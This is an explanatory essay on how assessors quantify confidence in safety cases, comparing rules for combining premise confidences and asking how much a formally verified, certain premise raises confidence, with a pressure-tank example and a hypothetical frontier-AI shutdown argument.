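# Confidence in safety cases and formal verification as a source of certain premises

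## What a safety case is, and what confidence in it means

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers write one for a nuclear plant or an aircraft, for example, and assessors judge whether it justifies putting the system into service. The argument has many premises, and assessors usually believe some more firmly than others. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a model of a system satisfies a precise specification, which seems to let assessors treat at least one premise as certain. If so, how much more confident can they be that the system is safe?

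Safety cases grew out of older ways of regulating dangerous machinery. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, traces the change from codes that told builders what to do, such as drilling rivet holes instead of punching them, to standards that tell developers what evidence to collect. DO-178C, the guideline for software on commercial aircraft, lists 71 objectives for the most critical software but gives no explicit account of why meeting them is enough. The writers of a safety case have more freedom to choose their evidence, but they must explain why it supports the conclusion. Many engineers use the wider term "assurance case", which also covers properties such as security.

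The British nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965, and aerospace, car making, healthcare and the management of high-rise buildings have since adopted it (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, became interested in 2024. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made them a research agenda that year. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's version, an "affirmative case" that the company undertook to write once a model could fully automate the work of its entry-level remote researchers. The case would identify the most pressing risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how the company had reduced them to an acceptable level.

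Feakins and her or his fellow safety engineers are not impressed by much of this work.

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI developers tend to justify a finished model at release, largely on the grounds that tests have found nothing wrong with it, whereas an engineer's safety case begins with the design and runs until decommissioning. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that engineers build an aircraft controller to a specification, but developers discover what a large AI model can do only after training it. This second difference bears more directly on proof, because a proof has to show that a system meets a specification.

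### A small safety case

An invented example helps explain the terms. A tank holds liquid under pressure, and a shutdown system, made up of sensors, a computer and a relief valve, is meant to prevent accidents.

| Part | Wording | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The shutdown system is acceptably safe for use on this tank. | Premises A and B, with sideclaim 1 |
| Premise A | The system prevents harm from excess pressure. | Premises A1 and A2, with sideclaim 2 |
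| Premise B | The system prevents harm from overheating. | A branch of its own, built like that of A |
| Sideclaim 1 | Excess pressure and overheating are the only hazards, and A and B still hold when both occur at once. | Hazard analysis |
| Premise A1 | The code meets its specification. | Formal proof |
| Premise A2 | The relief valve opens whenever the code orders it to. | Valve tests |
| Sideclaim 2 | The specification orders the valve open at every dangerous pressure, the sensor reads true, the computer runs the code as written, and an open valve relieves the pressure in time. | Reviews, calibration records, hardware tests |

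Every entry in the middle column is a claim, a statement that is either true or false. The top claim is the conclusion of the whole case. A premise, or subclaim, supports the claim above it, so A is a premise for the top claim and also the conclusion of the step beneath it. A sideclaim states the conditions under which one step of the argument is sound. Logically it is another premise, but Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, list it separately because such conditions are often the main source of the remaining doubt. Assurance 2.0 is their method for building and assessing safety cases. The tank case is an example, since sideclaim 2 is the longest entry in the table and the easiest to get wrong.

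Evidence enters at the bottom of a safety case in two steps. The engineers first state what they measured, for example that the valve opened in all 500 trials. They then infer something useful from it, such as that the valve opens whenever the code orders it to. Mistakes happen in the second step. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) illustrate this in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* with American warplanes of the Second World War. Returning aircraft had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. It would have been a mistake to infer that the fuselage needed the armour, because the sample contained only planes that had survived. The measurements showed where a plane could take damage and still fly home, so the statistician Abraham Wald advised putting the armour where the returning planes had fewer holes.

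A defeater is a specific reason to think that a claim or step in a safety case may be wrong. Suppose the engineers tested a clean valve in a workshop, but the liquid in the tank leaves deposits that could jam it. They must show that the deposits do no harm, change the valve or the safety case, or accept the concern as a residual doubt, which means they judge its risk to be tolerable.

### Deductive and inductive steps

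In a deductive step, the conclusion must be true if the premises are. In an inductive step, true premises make the conclusion likely or credible, but it could still be false. Safety cases usually contain both, and the wording of a sideclaim often determines whether a step is deductive or inductive.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, give an example from a hypothetical safety case about cyberattacks, which claims that a developer needs at most seven days to detect a new type of attack and take its AI system offline. Three premises support the claim: monitoring detects the attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within five days of that, and they take the system down within one more day. These periods add up to seven days, but the claim does not follow, because staff might wait between stages. Barrett and colleagues therefore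 add a sideclaim that the three activities follow each other without delay. This makes the step from the premises to the claim deductive, and a reviewer who suspects a delay can dispute the sideclaim directly.

The same case has an inductive step lower down. A successful test of the emergency shutdown protocol supports the claim about taking the system offline, provided that the test resembled real conditions. The defeater here is evidence that staff will not follow the protocol under pressure, a possibility that rewording the test report cannot remove.

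Rushby proposed in 2015 to confine uncertainty to the steps that bring in evidence and to make every step above them deductive. He argued that reviewers, like other people, look for confirmation of what they already believe. A deductive step at least gives them something definite to check, while an inductive one tempts the writer to add supporting material "just in case". He called the proposal radical and was unsure that it would work in practice. By 2024 Bloomfield and Rushby were arguing more firmly that if the premises only strongly suggest the conclusion, either the step is fallacious or a premise is missing. In 2025 they still preferred deductive steps but conceded that such steps are not always feasible.

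Making a step deductive does not make its conclusion certain. Premise A follows strictly from A1, A2 and sideclaim 2, but it can still be false if the sensor has drifted. Because the step is deductive, any doubt about A must be a doubt about one of those three written statements.

### Confidence, and the probabilities inside a claim

Confidence in a claim is an assessor's subjective probability that the claim is true, and doubt is one minus confidence. An assessor who is 95% confident that a valve opens on command has a doubt of 5%. Bloomfield and Rushby stress that these figures are judgements, preferably reached by consensus, rather than measured frequencies.

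Such a judgement involves two kinds of uncertainty, which Littlewood and Rushby (2012) explain with a coin in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. Someone who knows that a coin is fair still cannot predict the next toss. This is aleatory uncertainty, or uncertainty in the world, and no amount of study removes it. A real coin may also be slightly biased, so the chance of heads is itself uncertain. This is epistemic uncertainty, or uncertainty about the world, and it shrinks as someone tosses the coin many times and counts the heads. In the tank example, uncertainty about whether the valve sticks on a given day is aleatory, and uncertainty about how often valves of this type stick is epistemic. Uncertainty about whether a finished piece of code meets its specification is also epistemic, because the code either meets it or does not, and the assessor does not know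 which.

A probability can therefore appear in two places. It can be part of a claim, as in "the valve fails less than once in 10,000 demands", where a demand is an occasion on which the system has to act. It can also express how strongly an assessor believes a claim, whatever its wording. For example, the main channel of the protection system at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant ran about 100,000 lines of code, too much for anyone to plausibly claim that it was absolutely correct, so the requirement was a probability of failure on demand no worse than one in 1,000. The assessors' confidence that the channel met this requirement was a separate probability.

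Barrett and colleagues compare the second kind of probability to trust in a weather forecaster. If the forecaster predicts sun all day tomorrow, and such predictions have failed one time in 20, a listener may have 95% confidence in the forecast. The 95% describes the forecaster's reliability rather than the weather. The distinction is clearer when the forecast is itself a probability. If the forecaster predicts a 70% chance of rain, a listener can be more or less confident that 70% is the right figure. The comparison is limited because a forecaster has a long record of hits and misses and a new shutdown system has none, so its assessors cannot calculate their 95% from past results.

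Confusing confidence in a claim with the failure rate it states can hide a large risk. Suppose assessors are 95% confident that the valve fails less than once in 10,000 demands. If they are wrong, they know only that the true rate is higher. Nobody expects the valve to fail every time, but they can't rule that out from the claim alone. Across both cases, the chance of failure on the next demand could therefore be as high as 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 1, or about 5%.

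A developer can also trade one number against the other. They can assert that a system poses no cyber risk and accept low confidence in that claim, or assert only that the probability of harm costing more than some sum is under a stated percentage, which is easier to defend. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend putting the probability in the claim whenever a case needs an explicit figure for failure. They also allow a mixture, in which the claims express aleatory uncertainty and the assessors' confidence covers epistemic uncertainty.

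### What formal verification does

Formal verification begins with a model, a mathematical description of the system or its code. The specification states the required property, for instance that the program sends a command to open the valve whenever the pressure reading exceeds the limit. The proof then shows that the model satisfies the specification in every case the model allows. A common method is to show that the property holds when the program starts and that no step of the program can break it. Because such proofs are long and tedious, a program called a proof checker usually confirms that each inference follows the rules of logic.

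Engineers test a system by running it on chosen or random inputs, and must infer how it will behave on the rest. For very rare failures, this inference is far too weak. A catastrophic failure of an airliner must be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the whole operating life of all aircraft of its type, or about one failure in a billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby note that after a given number of hours without failure, and with no other information, the chance of running for the same number again without failure is only about one half. Tests alone would therefore have to run for about 115,000 years, or for more than a century with 1,000 copies of the system running at once.

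A proof avoids this arithmetic because it covers all the inputs at once, but it applies only to the model. A test of the installed system exercises the real valve, the real processor and the compiled code, and it can expose a fault that nobody thought to describe. A proof is also limited by its specification. The computer scientist Cliff Jones, whom Bloomfield and Rushby quote, held that one can at best prove that a program satisfies a formal specification, and that whether the specification does anything useful is "not susceptible to mathematical argument".

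### What it means to call a premise certain

"The code meets its specification" is an unconditional claim because its wording contains no probability, but assessors can still have different degrees of confidence in it. An assessor who has seen only a few tests may give the claim 60% confidence, while another who has studied a machine-checked proof may give it 99.9%.

A certain premise is one to which the assessor gives confidence 1 in the calculation, so that it adds no doubt to the claims above it. Giving a premise confidence 1 is a decision, and sometimes an easy one. Bloomfield and Rushby normally give probability 1 to a claim that only reports a measurement, such as the coverage a set of tests achieved, and assign the uncertainty to the step from the measurement to its meaning. It is a bigger decision for a claim like A1. Accepting a claim in the logical part of the assessment does not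 require giving it confidence 1. Rushby would weigh the evidence for a claim until it may count as a "settled fact" for the purposes of the argument, but in the Assurance 2.0 method that fact can still enter the later calculation with a confidence below 1.

The result of a proof has a third, conditional form: if the assumptions hold, the property holds. For the tank, the result might be that if the compiler translates the code correctly and the processor executes it as documented, the running program orders the valve open whenever the reading exceeds the limit. Any mathematical certainty the proof provides applies to this whole statement, not to its second half alone. An assessor who finds no fault in the proof and is 97% confident in the assumptions can be at least 97% confident that the running program behaves as specified. To use that behaviour as a certain premise, the assessor would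 also have to be certain of the compiler and the processor, or have other evidence that establishes the behaviour without relying on them.

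## Multiplying confidence and adding up doubt

An assessor who is unwilling to call any premise certain can give every premise a probability and calculate what those probabilities imply for the top claim. Engineers call this propagation, because the calculation carries confidence up from the evidence, one step of the argument at a time. The assessor treats a premise that rests on a proof like any other, but gives it a higher probability.

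*Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) proposes two simple rules for combining confidence in premises. The product rule multiplies the assessor's confidence in each premise, and the sum of doubts adds up the assessor's doubt about each one. In a deductive step, confidence in the conclusion should be at least as high as confidence that all the premises are true. It may be higher, because a conclusion can be true even when the argument for it fails. For example, if the pressure sensor on the tank reads slightly too high, sideclaim 2 is false, but the valve opens early and the system still prevents harm.

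### The product rule

Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that the code on the tank meets its specification (A1), 95% confident that the valve opens whenever the code signals it to (A2), and 90% confident in sideclaim 2. How confident should they be that all three are true?

The probability that two claims are both true is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. If learning that the code is correct would not change the assessor's opinion of the valve, the second probability is still 95%, and the probability of both claims is 0.99 × 0.95, or about 94%. If learning that both are true would not change the assessor's opinion of sideclaim 2 either, the probability of all three is 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 84.6%.

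The two "ifs" are the assumption of independence, which concerns the assessor's beliefs as much as the machinery. The valve and the code share no parts, but if the same careless firm supplied both, a fault in one is a reason to suspect the other.

Bloomfield and Rushby give an example from computing in which two claims are not independent. Several tasks share a processor, and the safety case claims that no task can take another's processor time and that no task can overwrite another's memory. The core of the operating system may enforce both protections. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident in each claim and thinks that only a fault in this core, which would break both protections, could make either claim false. The claims are then either both true or both false, so the assessor should be 95% confident in the pair, but the product rule gives 90.25%.

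A shared weakness therefore makes the product rule too pessimistic. In backup systems, where one working component is enough, a shared weakness instead makes multiplied failure rates too optimistic. Adding up the doubts in this example gives 90% confidence, so the correct answer is above the results of both rules, which counts against Bloomfield and Rushby's 2022 suggestion that reasonable estimates lie between the two.

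### Adding up doubt

The chance that at least one premise is false cannot be greater than the sum of the doubts about each premise. It may be smaller, because the sum counts twice any case in which two premises are both false. In the tank example, the doubts of 1%, 5% and 10% add up to 16%, so the assessor should be at least 84% confident in premise A.

For n premises with confidence c₁, c₂, …, cₙ, the rule is:

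confidence in the conclusion ≥ c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ − (n − 1)

If the right-hand side is negative, the bound is 0. Mathematicians call this the Fréchet lower bound.

*The Logic of Uncertainty* (Edgington, 1995) explains the rule with a matchbox of length 1 and two broken matches of lengths 0.9 and 0.8, laid lengthwise inside it. End to end they would measure 1.7, so to fit in the box they must overlap by at least 0.7. The lengths stand for the probabilities of two claims, and the overlap for the probability that both are true. Someone who is 90% confident in one claim and 80% confident in the other must therefore be at least 70% confident that both are true.

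The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) states the general theorem that in a valid argument, the uncertainty of the conclusion never exceeds the sum of the premises' uncertainties. This holds for any probabilities that obey the usual laws, so the premises need not be independent. The entry adds that if the premises are consistent and the argument needs every one of them, some assignment of probabilities makes the conclusion's uncertainty equal to that sum. A rule that uses only the confidence in each premise therefore cannot guarantee more confidence in the conclusion than this limit allows.

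Barrett and colleagues derive the correct inequality, but they mistakenly write that the doubts add up exactly when the premises are independent, and they list independence among the method's assumptions. The doubts add up exactly when no two premises can be false together, and independent premises can be. With independent doubts of 10% and 20%, both premises are false 2% of the time, so the chance that at least one is false is 28%, not 30%. The mistake does not change their results, but it could mislead someone choosing a rule, since the sum of doubts is the safe choice when nobody knows how the premises are related. In their 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby describe the sum as the most conservative of their formulas, with "no dependency assumptions".

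The product rule can give the wrong answer when premises are not independent. Edgington's example is a lottery with a million tickets, exactly one of which will win. The argument has a premise for each ticket, that it will not win, and its conclusion is that no ticket will win. The doubt about each premise is one in a million, so adding the doubts gives 1 and leaves a confidence of 0, which is correct, whereas the product rule gives about 37%. It fails here because if one ticket loses, each of the others is slightly more likely to win. A similar problem could arise in engineering if inspectors knew that one valve in a batch was defective but not which one.

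When the doubts are small and few, the choice of rule hardly matters. Bloomfield and Rushby applied both rules to a step with five premises and a sideclaim. With 99% confidence in each of the six parts, both rules give 94% confidence in the step. With 90% in each, the product rule gives 53%, while adding up the doubts leaves 40%. The rules differ mainly in how they treat cases where several parts fail together, which are rare when each part is unlikely to fail.

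### Seven parts of an AI safety case

Barrett and colleagues applied both rules to the argument that a developer needs at most seven days to detect a new type of cyberattack and take its AI system offline. They chose the numbers for illustration, and how assessors could arrive at real ones is a separate problem. Each of the three leaf claims, which are those that rest directly on evidence, has one figure for confidence in the claim given the evidence and another for confidence in a sideclaim about the quality of that evidence. A seventh figure gives confidence in the sideclaim that the three activities follow each other without delay.

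| Part of the argument | Confidence given the evidence | Confidence in the sideclaim | Product rule | Sum of doubts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects the attack within one day | 60% | 80% | 48% | 40% |
| Staff revise the safety case within five days | 90% | 90% | 81% | 80% |
| Staff take the system offline within one more day | 80% | 70% | 56% | 50% |
| The activities follow without delay | none | 80% | 80% | 80% |
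| **Whole fragment** | | | **17%** | **0%** |

Barrett and colleagues round the product to 0.2 in their main calculation. The seven doubts add up to 150%, so the formula for the sum of doubts gives minus 50%, which they raise to 0. This 0 is a lower limit and does not mean that the developer will certainly miss the deadline. Depending on how the parts are related, confidence that all seven hold could be anywhere from 0 to 60%, the figure for the weakest part. *Degradation in Probability Logic* describes how, in general, the range of possible probabilities for the conclusion widens as the number of premises grows, and in the extreme case runs from 0 to 1.

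Barrett and colleagues doubt that the three leaf claims are fully independent, because monitoring, revision and shutdown may share a budget, a team and research findings. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the product rule does not need independence here, because of how the claims are worded. The five days for revision start only when someone has detected the attack, and the last day starts only when the safety case no longer holds. If 81% and 56% are already conditional on the earlier stages succeeding, the product is exact. On this reading Bloomfield and Rushby get about 21.8% for the three claims, before allowing for the sideclaim about delay. The reply works only if the assessors answered the conditional question. An assessor asked only whether staff would revise the safety case on time might have had an ordinary week in mind rather than the week of an attack.

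Barrett and colleagues also worked backwards from a target of 95% confidence in the fragment. If all seven parts have the same confidence p, adding the doubts gives 7p − 6 = 0.95, so p is about 99.29%. Multiplying the confidences gives p⁷ = 0.95, so p is about 99.27%. Each part needs about 99.3% confidence under either rule because the seven parts share a total permitted doubt of 5%.

They expect this to be very difficult, especially for claims about what people will do. The claim that executives would switch off a profitable system within a day is a forecast, and few such forecasts deserve 99.3% confidence. The fragment is also only a small part of a full safety case, so the real requirement would be stricter. In addition, 95% may not be enough for a system that could do serious harm.

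### What certain premises change

A certain premise has a confidence of 1 and a doubt of 0, so it changes neither the product nor the sum, and the other premises share all the permitted doubt. The following table extends Barrett and colleagues' formulas to a case they did not calculate, in which some of the seven parts are certain. It keeps the target of 95% for the whole fragment.

| Certain parts | Uncertain parts | Confidence needed in each uncertain part, sum of doubts | Confidence needed in each uncertain part, product rule |
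|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 99.29% | 99.27% |
| 3 | 4 | 98.75% | 98.73% |
| 5 | 2 | 97.50% | 97.47% |
| 6 | 1 | 95.00% | 95.00% |

With three certain parts, the confidence required in each of the other four falls by only about half a percentage point, to 98.75%. But the doubt permitted in each rises by 75%, from 0.71% to 1.25%, which could significantly reduce the amount of testing a developer has to do. Even so, 98.75% is a high level of confidence to require in a forecast about executives.

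The more doubtful a premise was, the more it helps to make it certain. In the original example, confidence in the fragment was 17% by the product rule. It would rise to only 19% if the evidence for revision went from 90% to conclusive, but to 29% if the evidence for detection went from 60% to conclusive. A proof that takes a premise from 99% to certainty can raise the result by at most one percentage point under either rule. Developers who want more confidence in the whole case should therefore look first at the premises they doubt most, which may not be provable. None of the seven parts in the example is obviously suited to mathematical proof, since they concern monitoring, staff and the quality of tests.

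Calling a premise certain too readily also hides doubt. Suppose assessors treat three parts of the fragment as certain, are 98.75% confident in each of the other four, and report 95% confidence in the fragment as a whole. If they should have been only 99% confident in each of the first three, that adds three percentage points of doubt, and summing the doubts guarantees only 92% confidence, not the reported 95%.

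### Why bigger cases get lower scores

Under both rules, every premise that is less than certain lowers confidence in the conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a step with three premises and a sideclaim, each held with 99% confidence, which gives 96% for the conclusion. They then support each of those four parts with a similar step, and repeat this for two more levels. By the product rule, confidence in the top claim falls to 85%, then 52%, then 7%. By the sum of doubts, it reaches 0 at the fourth level, where the argument rests on 256 items, each at 99%.

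This fall in confidence may be justified. Edgington mentions the paradox of the preface, in which an author believes every statement in a book but is sure that the book contains a mistake. An argument that needs 256 separate claims to be true has many ways to fail, and a reader who is 99% sure of each claim should be less than 99% sure that all of them are true.

Multiplying confidences can mislead someone comparing safety cases, because a careful team that writes down its assumptions can get a lower score than a team that leaves them unstated. If the engineers left sideclaim 2 out of the tank's safety case, the product for premise A would rise from about 85% to 94%, even though the sensor would be just as likely to drift.

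Splitting one large step into several smaller ones has a similar effect, unless the assessors reconsider their figures. Under DO-178C, developers of the less critical aircraft software argue directly from the code to the high-level requirements, which state what the software must do. For more critical software they add an intermediate stage of low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to write code from. If an assessor gives the single large step 90% and each of two smaller steps 90%, the more careful argument gets only 81%. But the smaller steps are easier to check, and if they deserve 97% each, the result is 94%, which is higher than for the single step. Bloomfield and Rushby expect this to happen when the intermediate stage brings better methods of verification. They also allowed assessors to adjust the result by a factor for the strength of the reasoning, but Barrett and colleagues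 object that such adjustments are subjective and make assessments hard to reproduce.

The rules also count extra support as an extra requirement. To adapt a symbolic example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suppose the tank's system needs a true sensor reading, with a doubt of 1/11, and at least one of two relief valves, each with a doubt of 2/11. With one valve, the doubts add up to 3/11, or 27%. Including the second valve raises the total to 5/11, or 45%, even though it cannot make things worse, because either valve is enough. A refined version of the theorem gives less weight to a premise when the conclusion can be reached without it, which brings the limit on doubt back to 3/11.

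Neither result depends on how the argument is organised. The product rule multiplies the figures for all the evidence and assumptions at the bottom of the case, and the order and grouping of figures don't affect a product or a sum. Unless the assessors make their own adjustments, two safety cases with the same figures at the bottom get the same score, even if one contains much better reasoning.

In 2022 Bloomfield and Rushby knew that the absolute numbers were low. They asked how modern aircraft could have such good safety records when these calculations give so little confidence in them. Part of their answer was that a general rule for combining premises leaves out aircraft's backup systems and the controllers that correct small errors many times a second. They still thought then that the numbers were useful for comparing versions of an argument and finding its weak points.

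By 2025 they no longer recommended either rule for general use, though they kept both for cases that suit them, such as the stages of the cyberattack argument. They had concluded that some premises in an argument cover different circumstances, while others support the same claim in different ways, so that a second one should increase confidence. This difference does not affect the logic, because an assessor has to accept every premise before accepting the conclusion. But it can determine whether another premise should raise or lower the calculated probability, so they replaced the general rules with separate formulas for different kinds of step.

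## Rules that depend on how the premises relate

Bloomfield and Rushby's newer formulas distinguish premises that describe separate checks for the same fault, premises that cover separate hazards, and premises that matter only if another premise is true. The formulas apply only to arguments that assessors have judged logically sound, so they measure the doubt that remains after the assessors have accepted every premise.

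### Concerns and what removes them

In this method, the assessors start with every scenario that fits what they know about the system and judge how likely each one is. Bloomfield and Rushby call a scenario in which the claim is false a concern. Evidence for a premise lets the assessors rule out some concerns, which raises their confidence in the claim by the probability of those concerns.

In the report, a rectangle stands for all the concerns, and each coloured shape on it shows the share that one premise eliminates. The uncovered area is the remaining doubt. Two shapes may overlap, lie side by side, or sit one inside the other, and each arrangement has its own formula.

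After combining the premises, the assessors multiply the result by their confidence in the sideclaim. They may also apply a factor for the strength of the inference. With a single premise at 80%, an inference factor of 95% and a sideclaim at 90%, confidence in the claim is 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.90, or 68.4%.

### Diverse premises

Suppose a team must show that a program contains no unreachable code, such as debugging routines that the developers have switched off. A fault may switch such code on again, with unpredictable results. The tests do not quite cover enough of the program, so the team adds static analysis, in which a tool examines the code without running it. Bloomfield and Rushby assume 95% confidence that testing rules out unreachable code and 90% confidence that static analysis does.

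The doubts are 5% and 10%. If the two methods fail independently, static analysis removes 90% of the concerns that testing has left. The remaining doubt is 10% of 5%, or 0.5%, and confidence in the claim is 99.5%. For n diverse premises with doubts d₁, d₂, …, dₙ, the rule is:

doubt in the claim = d₁ × d₂ × … × dₙ

The product rule would give 85.5% for the same figures, because it calculates the chance that both methods succeeded, whereas the product of doubts calculates the chance that both failed. Assessors must still accept both premises, so the team cannot excuse a poor test report by pointing to the static analysis.

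Independence matters a lot when the premises are weak. With two premises at 49% each, the formula gives 74%, but the correct confidence could be anywhere from 49%, if both remove the same concerns, to 98%, if they remove entirely different ones.

Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, considered independence unlikely. An engineer who learns that the tests did not represent real use may also doubt that the team understood the system well enough to specify it correctly. Bloomfield and Littlewood calculated the effect of such shared weaknesses on two test campaigns. Each campaign would leave a doubt of 10% even if its assumptions were true, and there is a 10% chance that they are false. One campaign alone gives 81% confidence. A second raises this to 89.1% if the chance that both sets of assumptions are false is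 1%, as it would be under independence. If that chance is 5%, confidence rises only to 85.5%, and if the assumptions are always false together, the second campaign adds nothing.

The rectangle also represents complete doubt, whereas assessors usually have some confidence in a claim before they see any evidence. Suppose an assessor was already 80% confident in the claim about unreachable code because the developers have a good record. Testing alone would raise this to 95%, and static analysis alone would raise it to 90%, so both figures include the same initial 80%. If the errors of the two methods are independent, Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, gives about 97.7% for both together. If the assessor had started at 50%, it would give about 99.4%. The product of doubts is therefore nearly right for an assessor who was undecided, but its result is too high for one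 who was already fairly confident.

### Premises that divide up the hazards

Premises may instead cover separate parts of a problem. Bloomfield and Rushby take a system with two hazards and divide the concerns into three parts: the first hazard alone, the second alone, and everything else, including both at once. On the tank, these would be excess pressure, overheating, and all other cases. The assessors give each part a weight, which is its share of the total concerns, and a confidence that applies only within that part. The rule is a weighted average:

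confidence in the claim = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

If three parts have weights of 60%, 30% and 10% and confidences of 90%, 95% and 80%, the weighted sum is 54 + 28.5 + 8, or 90.5%. The sideclaim is that the parts do not overlap and leave nothing out. Multiplying by 99% confidence in the sideclaim lowers the total to 89.6%.

Whether 90.5% is the right figure depends on the claim. If each weight is the chance that a dangerous event is of that kind, 90.5% is the probability that the system copes with the next dangerous event. It is too high for the claim that the system copes with every dangerous event, because that requires all three premises to be true, and the assessors are only 80% confident in one of them.

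### Nested premises and chains

Sometimes one premise eliminates only concerns that another also eliminates. For example, a short series of tests adds nothing to a longer series that includes all the same tests. Confidence in the claim is then the highest confidence in any one premise. Bloomfield and Rushby see no practical reason to argue this way, but they keep the formula as a cautious estimate for diverse premises whose independence nobody can justify. For the unreachable code, the formula gives 95% confidence before accounting for any doubt about the sideclaim.

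Other premises build on each other, like the three stages of the seven-day shutdown of an AI system. The rule for such a chain is:

confidence in the claim = P(first) × P(second, given the first) × P(third, given the first two)

This is the product rule with conditional figures, which gave 21.8% for the shutdown.

The step that supports premise A on the tank is also a chain, because correct code cannot make up for a stuck valve or a false sensor reading.

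### Seven answers from the same figures

Bloomfield and Rushby compare their formulas on a step with three premises, held with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8.

| How the premises relate | Calculation | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown (sum of doubts) | 1 − (0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2) | 0.55 |
| All needed, independent (product rule) | 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 | 0.612 |
| Each builds on the ones before | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 |
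| Separate parts, equal weights | (0.9 + 0.85 + 0.8) ÷ 3 | 0.85 |
| Separate parts, weights of 50%, 30% and 20% | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.8 | 0.865 |
| One contains the others | highest of the three | 0.9 |
| Diverse and independent | 1 − 0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2 | 0.997 |

These results are not quite comparable, because the chain needs two extra figures (0.89 for the second premise if the first is true, and 0.95 for the third if both others are) and in the divided cases each confidence applies only within its own part. Still, the doubt ranges from 0.45 to 0.003, a factor of 150. Deciding how the premises relate can therefore matter far more than refining the confidence in any one of them. This gives a team that wants a high score an incentive to describe its premises as diverse. Assessors who do not know whether premises overlap can try several formulas, as Bloomfield and Rushby advise,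 and investigate further if the answers differ significantly.

In *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) also choose the rule according to how the premises relate, with one family of rules for premises that support the same claim and another for premises about different claims. Each claim has three numbers that add up to 1, for belief, disbelief and uncertainty, instead of a single probability. After r favourable and s unfavourable observations, the uncertainty is normally 2 ÷ (r + s + 2). For the relief valve that opened in all 500 trials, belief would be 99.6% and uncertainty 0.4%. More trials would reduce the uncertainty but never to 0, so under this scheme no amount of testing can make a premise certain.

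### A certain premise under each rule

Bloomfield and Rushby do not work out what happens when assessors treat a premise as certain. The following table extends their formulas to that case, using their examples and leaving out doubt about the sideclaims.

| Structure | Premise that becomes certain | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain (seven-day shutdown) | Detection, previously 48% | 21.8% | 45.4% |
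| Division (two hazards) | First hazard, previously 90% | 90.5% | 96.5% |
| Division (two hazards) | All other cases, previously 80% | 90.5% | 92.5% |
| Diverse premises (unreachable code) | Static analysis, previously 90% | 99.5% | 100% |

In a chain, a premise that is certain drops out of the calculation, as it does under the product rule. A proof that made premise A1 on the tank certain would raise confidence in premise A only from 84.6% to 85.5%.

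In a division, making one premise certain removes only that premise's weighted share of the doubt. The first hazard has a doubt of 10% and a weight of 60%, so certainty about it adds six percentage points to the weighted average. The remaining cases have a doubt of 20% but a weight of only 10%, so certainty about them adds two. To raise the weighted average, a developer should therefore multiply each doubt by its weight before deciding what to work on.

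When premises are diverse, certainty about one makes the others redundant, because the doubts are multiplied together and a doubt of 0 makes the product 0. Bloomfield and Littlewood give an example with two lines of argument. One is a proof that a program implements its specification, with a 10% doubt about whether the specification captures what the engineers wanted. The other is a test campaign that gives 81% confidence by itself. If the doubts about their assumptions are independent, the two together give 98.1% confidence. If the specification is certainly right, the proof alone gives 100% and the tests add nothing. Certainty about one premise also makes the others redundant when premises are nested, since a premise that removes every concern must contain all the others.

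Certainty about a premise makes a claim certain only if the premise fully supports the claim. Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025), in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, consider an algorithm with both test results and a formal proof. They are 90% confident that the engineers ran and recorded the tests correctly, but think that even perfect records would give only 17% support to the claim that the algorithm is correct. They are 50% confident in the proof, which no expert has fully reviewed, but a correct proof would establish the claim. If there are no other grounds for confidence, multiplying the doubts left by the tests and the proof gives about 42% doubt, or 58% confidence in the claim. Certainty about the test records would add less than one percentage point, while certainty about the proof would raise confidence to 100%.

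### Doubt about the sideclaim

In the example of unreachable code, Bloomfield and Rushby assume 90% confidence in the sideclaim that testing and static analysis are adequately diverse and independent. This lowers the total confidence from 99.5% to 89.55%. Making the static analysis certain would raise it only to 90%, and all the remaining doubt would then be about the sideclaim.

They take the 89.55% as a sign that diversity adds little when confidence in the sideclaim is low. But it is less than the 95% for testing alone, which suggests that adding a second check lowered confidence. This happens because the formula gives the claim no credit when the sideclaim is false. If the only problem is that the two methods share a weakness, the tests still count. If they still justify 95%, the total is at least 0.90 × 99.5% + 0.10 × 95%, or 99.05%. If the static analysis is certain to have ruled out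 unreachable code, its independence from the tests does not matter.

The 90% limit makes more sense if the sideclaim covers something both methods need, for instance that the team checked the version of the program that runs in the product. If the team checked another version, even a perfect analysis would not support the claim. Before treating a premise as certain, assessors therefore need to separate doubts about how the premises relate from doubts about the conditions under which that premise supports the claim.

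*Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* (Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues, 2025) treats a failed sideclaim less harshly. It classifies each claim as true, false or uncertain, and a claim becomes uncertain if its sideclaim is false or uncertain. In the paper's example, tests show that a machine-learning tool finds cracks in images about as well as human experts do. The experts might find more cracks by inspecting the structure in person, so the claim that the tool matches a physical inspection stays uncertain.

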